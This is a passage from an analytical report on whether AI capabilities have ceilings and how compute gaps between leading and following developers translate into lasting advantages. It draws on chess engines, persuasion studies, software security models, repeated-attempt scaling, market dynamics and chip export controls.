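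| Time per game (seconds, plus a little per move) | Elo gap, balanced openings | Elo gap, unbalanced openings | Pair rating gap, balanced openings | Pair rating gap, unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 165 | 155 | 185 |
| 60 | 72 | 164 | 205 | 221 |

Giving both engines six times as much time narrowed the gap between them on one measure, left it unchanged on another and widened it on the pair rating. The extra time version 14 needed to match version 17 also grew, from about six times as long in the short games to about 16 times as long in the longer ones, though the second figure is an extrapolation because the raw results stop at eight times. Whether the weaker engine is catching up depends on how much a drawn game counts.

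These matches compare algorithms on equal hardware, but they also contain evidence about compute, which is less favorable to the idea that chess has no ceiling. When version 14 alone got four times as long, it recovered 124 points in the short games and 76 in the longer ones, even from unbalanced openings. Each doubling of its thinking time was worth an average of about 62 points at the faster speed and 38 at the slower. Returns also diminish for other engines. On a hobbyist's page of *time odds matches*, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points from four successive doublings. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the last tenfold increase in search added 137 points to a small engine, much less than earlier increases did.

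*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a constant conversion, in which a tenfold speed-up adds about 329 points at any level. At 38 points per doubling, it would add only about 126. The versions and conditions differ, but the constant looks too high for engines that already think for a long time. At a fixed compute ratio, the gap between two copies of the same chess engine therefore seems to shrink slowly as both get faster. Chess is also a finite game, so perfect play exists even though nobody knows it. The claim that chess has no ceiling therefore applies only to the range of compute that anyone is likely to use.

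### Why a phone has reached a ceiling against people

Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. Thompson and colleagues put the best engine of July 2021 at a rating of 3547 and the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882. With that 665-point gap, Carlsen would score about 2%, or one draw every 24 games. Ten times the compute would add about 242 points to the engine's rating and lower his score to one draw every 93 games. Someone who only wants to beat people would hardly notice the improvement, but the engine with more compute would score 80% against the original.

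The engine's score against a human opponent of fixed strength approaches 100% and can go no higher, whereas a rival engine can also get stronger. The exact numbers are uncertain because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. The Stockfish project considers it almost impossible to rate its engine on the human scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

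Strong engines can also make contests between people closer. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) examines classical chess around September 2020, when Stockfish 12 was released as a free engine about 130 points stronger than the previous version. In 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, the share of draws exceeded its highest monthly level before the pandemic. Over-the-board play had largely stopped that year, so the change is hard to date precisely. Still, one would expect more draws if players on both sides prepared with the same better tool and their gains canceled out.

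### Persuasion

Fogelson and colleagues list rhetorical persuasiveness among the abilities that a few wealthy developers would dominate if it proved unbounded in the terms that matter. The evidence on model size suggests a ceiling for short messages. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that the best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. The best models already did both almost without fail, so they had little room left to improve in these ways.

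Conversations leave more room for improvement in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that ten times the compute made a model about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Followers can use both techniques, so extra compute protects a leader's advantage less in persuasion than in Hex.

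*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that human skill is not the ceiling for persuasion, but it does not show how two models compare with each other.

Competition could remove the ceiling on persuasion. A single persuader can at most win its listener over, so its success has a maximum. When two persuaders argue opposite sides, each one's success depends on the other. If listeners chose between them as in the Bradley-Terry model, the better-funded persuader would keep its odds of *R^α* at any scale. The absence of a ceiling on competitive persuasion remains an assumption until it is tested by having larger and smaller models argue against each other before the same listeners, at several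 levels of compute.

There are also reasons to expect a ceiling on persuasion even when two sides compete. Listeners have limited time and some settled opinions, and most issues have only so many relevant facts. If both sides present the best case available, listeners will decide based on their values, and more compute on either side won't change anyone's mind.

### Attack and defense in computer security

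Some harmful uses of AI have a fixed threshold. Once a model can reliably reproduce a known software flaw, a better model adds little to that danger, and followers reach the threshold some months after the leaders. Fogelson and colleagues contrast these thresholds with quantities that may be unbounded or depend on rank, such as the number of targets attacked, the speed of exploitation and the ability to adapt to active defenders.

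Safety depends on how attack and defense change together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, further investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

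A small calculation shows why it can happen in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a side with one unit of compute finds each flaw with probability *p*. A side with ten units gets ten independent chances at each flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws that it finds and the defender misses.

| Probability that one unit of compute finds a flaw (%) | Usable flaws, equal compute | Usable flaws, attacker has ten times as much | Usable flaws, defender has ten times as much |
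|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 59 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 71 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 95 | 4.75 | 5 | about 0 |
| 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 0 |

With equal compute, the number of usable flaws rises and then falls as both sides improve. A tenfold advantage helps the attacker a lot in the early rows but not at all in the last, because the finite number of flaws acts as a ceiling and the defender has found nearly all of them.

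The result depends on that stock staying fixed, but programmers write new code every day, which adds new flaws. The two sides race to find each one. If each side's chance of finding a flaw in a given hour is proportional to its compute, an attacker with ten times the defender's compute finds it first in 10 cases out of 11, however much compute they have in total. This is the Bradley-Terry lottery again, with an exponent of one. The danger can still shrink as the defender's compute grows, because the defender then takes less time to find the flaw too. But users must also install the repair, and faster search does not shorten that delay.

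Attack and defense may also improve at different rates. Fogelson and colleagues observe that one model may be better at finding flaws and another at writing repairs or detecting intruders. The argument that whoever has more compute will have a lasting advantage therefore depends on a steady supply of new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models give the opposite result when both sides invest heavily.

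### Trading, law and rewards for being ahead

In some fields, the reward depends on rank, so a lead of any size is enough. Fogelson and colleagues call performance measures in such fields positional and give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. They point out that two developers can converge on the same performance while the one with more compute wins every time, because it is still slightly ahead at any given time.

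Suppose that Jones's random numbers lie between 0 and 1, so that quality has a ceiling, and that the leader draws twice as many as the follower. The average gap between their best numbers is 0.043 when the follower draws 10 and the leader draws 20, and 0.0005 when they draw 1,000 and 2,000. The leader wins two times in three in both cases, so the gap in rewards stays the same even though the gap in quality almost disappears.

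This works only if whoever awards the prize can see the difference. If a judge compares two proposals with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05, a proposal that is better by 0.043 wins about 81% of the time, and one that is better by 0.0005 wins barely more than half. A lead therefore brings almost no advantage once it is much smaller than the judge's error.

Trading on financial markets has little noise of this kind. When two programs detect the same mispriced share, the exchange fills the order that arrives first, even if it is ahead by only a millionth of a second. This makes it easy to argue that the leader's advantage is permanent, but the leader could win ever smaller sums. Prices are partly unpredictable, which limits how good forecasts can get. As two traders' forecasts approach that limit, they agree more closely on what a share is worth and have less to win from each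 other.

A lawsuit is different because judges and juries vary in their decisions, and because the facts and the law constrain both sides. Only a finite number of statutes and precedents bear on a case, and once both sides have found them, a better model may have little to add. The leader's advantage should last longest where the two sides also compete on volume, for example by searching millions of documents before a deadline. In both trading and law, the argument that there is no ceiling is based on how rewards work, not on measured returns to compute, so it still assumes that even a very small lead is rewarded.

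### Open-ended discovery

Research seems the most natural candidate for a capability with no ceiling, since every answer raises new questions, but existing tests can barely measure it. In September 2026, the FrontierMath collection included a run on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra, which had just exhausted the collection's hardest tier, solved two, and the other models solved none.

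Astra leads by two solved problems to none, but the margin is too small to show how fast ability grows with compute. A rival with the same 3% chance per problem that Astra's result suggests would still solve none of the 68 about 13% of the time. Low scores are also a poor guide to future scores, as the rapid rise on FrontierMath's Tier 4 showed. The Erdős set has a maximum score of 68, but more open problems could be added.

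Whether the leader keeps its advantage in discovery depends on how the value of ideas varies, which Jones's game of random numbers can also illustrate. Suppose a developer tries a number of ideas proportional to its compute and keeps the best one.

- If no idea can be worth more than some maximum, both developers' best ideas approach it and the gap closes.
- If very good ideas become exponentially rarer as their value rises, the leader's best idea beats the follower's by a constant amount, which depends only on the compute ratio.
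- If great ideas are less rare than that, and the number worth more than *v* falls as 1/*v*², a leader with ten times the compute finds a best idea about three times as valuable as the follower's. The difference in value then grows as both budgets grow.

These cases produce the same saturating, logarithmic and steeper returns described in earlier sections. Little is known here because it is hard to estimate how value is distributed among ideas nobody has had yet. It is plausible and well argued that discovery has no ceiling, but nobody has shown it.

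The usual reply is that each particular problem is finite. Thompson and colleagues, who also measured returns to compute in applied science, provide an example in weather forecasting. Between 1956 and 2017, the computing power that American government forecasters used grew nearly a trillionfold. Each tenfold increase cut the error in temperature forecasts three days ahead by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and the error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The error will not reach zero, as this trend would predict after nine more tenfold increases, because measurements of the atmosphere are imperfect and small differences in the starting conditions grow into large differences in the weather.

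Thompson and colleagues found that the oil company BP's success rate in exploratory drilling rose by about 43 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, after adjusting for wells getting harder to find. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by that much at most twice. Performance can therefore rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, even over a trillionfold range, and still have a ceiling just beyond the data.

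Even if each problem is finite, the supply of problems may be endless, as with larger and larger boards in Hex. The leader would then always solve the next problem first, and followers would solve it later at lower cost. The value of being first depends on whether the leader can keep the result to itself. A follower can read a published proof on the day it appears, but it has to rediscover a trade secret or wait for a patent to expire.

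## What does more compute still buy once abilities are equal?

When a follower's model matches the leader's on some task, a leader with more chips can still do far more of that task. A developer trains a model once but uses compute every time the model runs. The leader can use its extra chips to run more copies of its model, get answers sooner or make more attempts at each problem.

### Ten times the copies

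When two developers' models are equally capable, the one with more compute can still get more work done. Suppose both developers' models complete a certain kind of software repair 80% of the time and use 2 million tokens per attempt. The follower's chips can process 10 billion tokens a day and the leader's 100 billion. The follower can then make 5,000 attempts a day and complete 4,000 repairs, while the leader can make 50,000 attempts and complete 40,000.

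Completed work per day is *K × q / τ*, where *K* is the number of tokens the chips can process in a day, *q* is the success rate and *τ* is the number of tokens per attempt. If *q* and *τ* are the same for both developers, the ratio of their outputs equals the ratio of their *K* values. Progress that both developers share widens the absolute difference in output. For example, an improvement that halves the tokens per attempt doubles both outputs, so the leader's margin grows from 36,000 repairs a day to 72,000.

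RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) applies this reasoning to countries. It treats AI systems as "virtual employees" and argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can field ten times as many. The commentary's own chart gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio closer to six. A country with few chips can put enough of them into one training run to match the best model, and then lack the capacity to run that model across its economy.

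Ten times the work is rarely worth ten times as much, because people do the most valuable tasks first. If the best task is worth $1 million, the second $500,000, the third $333,000 and so on, the first 4,000 tasks are worth about $8.9 million in total and the first 40,000 about $11.2 million, only 26% more. Extra capacity is worth more if value falls off more slowly than this. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much a developer earns by using growing compute for more tasks, and expect this to vary a great deal by field.

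Extra copies of an AI speed up a project only if the work can be split. If a tenth of the project has to happen in sequence, ten copies finish it about five times faster than one, and no number of copies can make it more than ten times faster.

For open-weight models, the advantage of more compute goes to whoever owns the chips. An American cloud company can run a Chinese open-weight model for its customers, so the developer's shortage of chips doesn't limit how many people use the model. The shortage still limits how much the developer can earn by serving the model itself and how many experiments it can run.

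More compute for running models can also make equal abilities temporary. Epoch AI notes that leading companies can use more copies of the best models for their own research. In April 2026, it judged the benefit to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If the resulting discoveries stayed private, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

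### More attempts at one problem

A leader can also use its extra compute to attempt the same task many times. Suppose each developer in the first example has only 5,000 repairs to do each day. The leader can then make ten attempts at each one. If the attempts are independent and a test shows which of them worked, the leader fails on about one repair in ten million. It completes practically all 5,000, while the follower completes 4,000, so ten times the compute produces only 25% more finished repairs.

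In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight DeepSeek model up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

They found that the share of problems solved, *c*, often follows

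*ln c ≈ a × k^b*

where *k* is the number of attempts and both *a* and *b* are negative. The table shows a curve of this form drawn through the two SWE-bench results. The values above 250 attempts are an extrapolation.

| Follower's attempts per problem | Follower solves (%) | Leader solves with ten times as many attempts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 32.1 | 49.5 | 17.4 |
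| 100 | 49.5 | 64.8 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 64.8 | 76.5 | 11.7 |
| 10,000 | 76.5 | 84.7 | 8.2 |

No model can solve more than 100% of the problems, so the gap eventually closes, as it does for any bounded measure. Models approach that limit slowly because problems differ in difficulty. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability *(1 − p)^k*, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the average failure rate over many problems follows a power law instead. As Fogelson and colleagues summarize the explanation, the model soon solves the easy problems, leaving those it almost never gets right.

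More attempts don't help if *p* is zero. Brown and colleagues gave eight small models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming contests, and no model solved any of them.

The developer also needs a way to recognize a correct answer. On school competition mathematics, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues used common methods to choose one final answer, such as a majority vote, this hundredfold increase in compute raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at best, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

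Followers can use repeated attempts too. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. However, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a developer who uses a tenth as much training compute needs about 25 times as much compute per task to get the same result. A follower short of chips can supply that much for a few important problems but not for millions of customers.

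Newer models still gain from extra attempts, though most of the gain comes early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. Success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Models needed between 3 and 14 submissions to get 90% of the improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained 25 points if they were told whether each answer was right and 9 if they weren't.

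The benefit of letting models work longer on each problem varied just as much. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, in a test of only 12 problems. Nearly doubling an already large budget on the coding test SWE-bench Pro added 0.3 points. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

These results make it harder to say when two models are equal. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks at large token budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss part of their advantage. Two models that tie at 1 million tokens may score very differently at 10 million. A follower has matched the leader only if their scores stay equal as the budget rises.

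Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) found diminishing returns in a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grew with spending per task. Every model's curve eventually flattened, while the cost of human work rose steadily with the length of the task. For each hour a human would need, GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks. One attempt therefore cost roughly $10 on the shorter tasks and $240 on the longer ones, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On that stretch of the curve, ten times the spending doubled the horizon, and further along it added almost nothing.

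Ord warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models might be too high, and that some models submitted answers only when the budget ran out, which makes a curve look flat too early. He also argued that the cost per hour of human work was rising from one leading model to the next. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes this. It found no increase in cost relative to human labor at successive models' horizons, and reports that horizons still doubled about every three months when it capped spending per task at 1/32 of the human cost. That dispute is about the trend across models, but the flattening within each model's curve matters more here, because it means a leader can't extend its lead much by spending ever more on the same task.

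### Advantages that outlast better performance

Pilz and colleagues argue that a leader may keep dominating a market after its performance advantage has faded. One reason is lock-in. If a company builds a model into products that customers already use, switching takes effort even when a rival's model is just as good. They give the example of Google, which in 2023 was adding its chatbot Bard to its search engine and office software. They also mention network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, and exclusionary tactics against smaller competitors.

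A leader can also use early profits to gain economies of scale. Suppose two developers each spend $500 million to create equal models, and the follower sells 100 trillion tokens while the leader sells 1,000 trillion. To recover its development costs, the follower must charge an extra $5 per million tokens, and the leader only 50 cents. The leader can therefore charge less even if both pay the same for electricity and chips. Epoch AI calls research costs the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so these costs are large enough for the difference to matter. The argument is weaker against open-weight models, because a company that hosts one doesn't have to recover the cost of developing it.

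Cloutier and colleagues noted that part of Claude's appeal comes from the software around the model. That is an advantage in engineering rather than compute, and a well-organized follower could copy it.

### Are buyers switching to cheaper models?

Buyers use cheap models heavily, but there is little evidence that they are abandoning expensive ones. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. It attributes their popularity to their low cost and the demand for capable open models.

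Both figures overstate the shift. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter's rankings are misleading because, for example, most Claude users probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Token counts also don't reflect prices. A model that costs a tenth as much per token brings in only a fifth of the revenue on twice the volume.

Revenue suggests the opposite. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion, nearly all of it added since the company released its coding product Claude Code in May 2025. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than leading closed ones. Anthropic competes with those models, so this is weak evidence by itself, but its revenue growth would be hard to explain if most large customers had switched to them.

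None of this shows what buyers would do if the models were truly equal. The best open-weight models were still several months behind in 2026, and customers may be paying for that difference. The growth on both sides could also come from new uses. Testing whether buyers switch would require data on the same customers' spending before and after a cheap model caught up on the work they do.

### When better models stop earning more

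The compute gap between leaders and followers depends partly on whether a lead is profitable. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the gap may shrink if revenue stops growing fast enough to justify larger training runs.

For example, suppose the leader spends $10 billion a year on training, the follower spends $1 billion, and the leader earns a premium of $20 billion a year for its better model. Suppose also that the premium is proportional to the leader's advantage in a bounded ability that follows the loss formula, with an exponent of 0.155. If the leader cut its budget to $3 billion, it would save $7 billion a year but lose about 48% of its advantage. That loss would initially reduce its revenue by $9.6 billion a year, so it keeps spending. But the advantage shrinks by 19% a year even if the ratio of their budgets stays fixed. After about a year and a half, the premium falls below $14.6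 billion, and the cut would save more than it loses in revenue.

The compute ratio then falls from 10 to 3. If returns are logarithmic, the gap on abilities without a ceiling would also shrink, to less than half its earlier size, because the logarithm of 3 is less than half the logarithm of 10. Followers could therefore partly catch up on an ability without a ceiling because customers had stopped paying for one that has a ceiling.

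This may not happen soon, for several reasons. Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue has so far grown quickly enough to support the spending. The premium needn't fade where customers pay for an ability that has no ceiling, or pay only for the best model. Governments may also fund a lead for military reasons. A leader that trains less can use the spare chips to serve customers, so its lead in running capacity could survive or even grow.

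### What can export controls achieve?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In Fogelson and colleagues' reading, the effect of such controls depends on whether an ability has a ceiling. If it does, controls only delay a rival, which will get close to the ceiling as long as its chips and algorithms keep improving. If it doesn't, controls can sustain a gap indefinitely by holding down the rival's compute.

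The number of copies of a model that a country can run has no ceiling, which strengthens the case for compute controls. RAND argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run, since even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models. A restricted country could therefore match the leader's model but do only a fraction as much work with it.

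It's unclear so far how well the export controls work. Asia Society says the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States tightened its controls, though most measured lags are longer than that. Anthropic calls the controls very successful and says Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. RAND describes a very large failure in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, giving China as much computing power as about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small gap in models could therefore mean that the controls don't work, that they leak, or that they will have a larger effect later.

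Delaying a rival may be enough for the side that imposes the controls. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects AI to be capable enough to change the balance of power. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety testing. A delay also gives defenders longer to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. The extra time helps less where attackers have a lasting advantage, as Pilz and colleagues fear they may in biotechnology.

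If effective compute grows 11.8-fold a year, a leader needs about 12 times a follower's compute for a 12-month lead and about 140 times for a 24-month lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the leading companies' compute differed by the same factor, the lead would be just under 12 months. To reach 24 months, the United States would also have to stop distillation or keep better algorithms private. Faster shared progress would shorten the lead, but defenders with better models could also get more done in each month of it.
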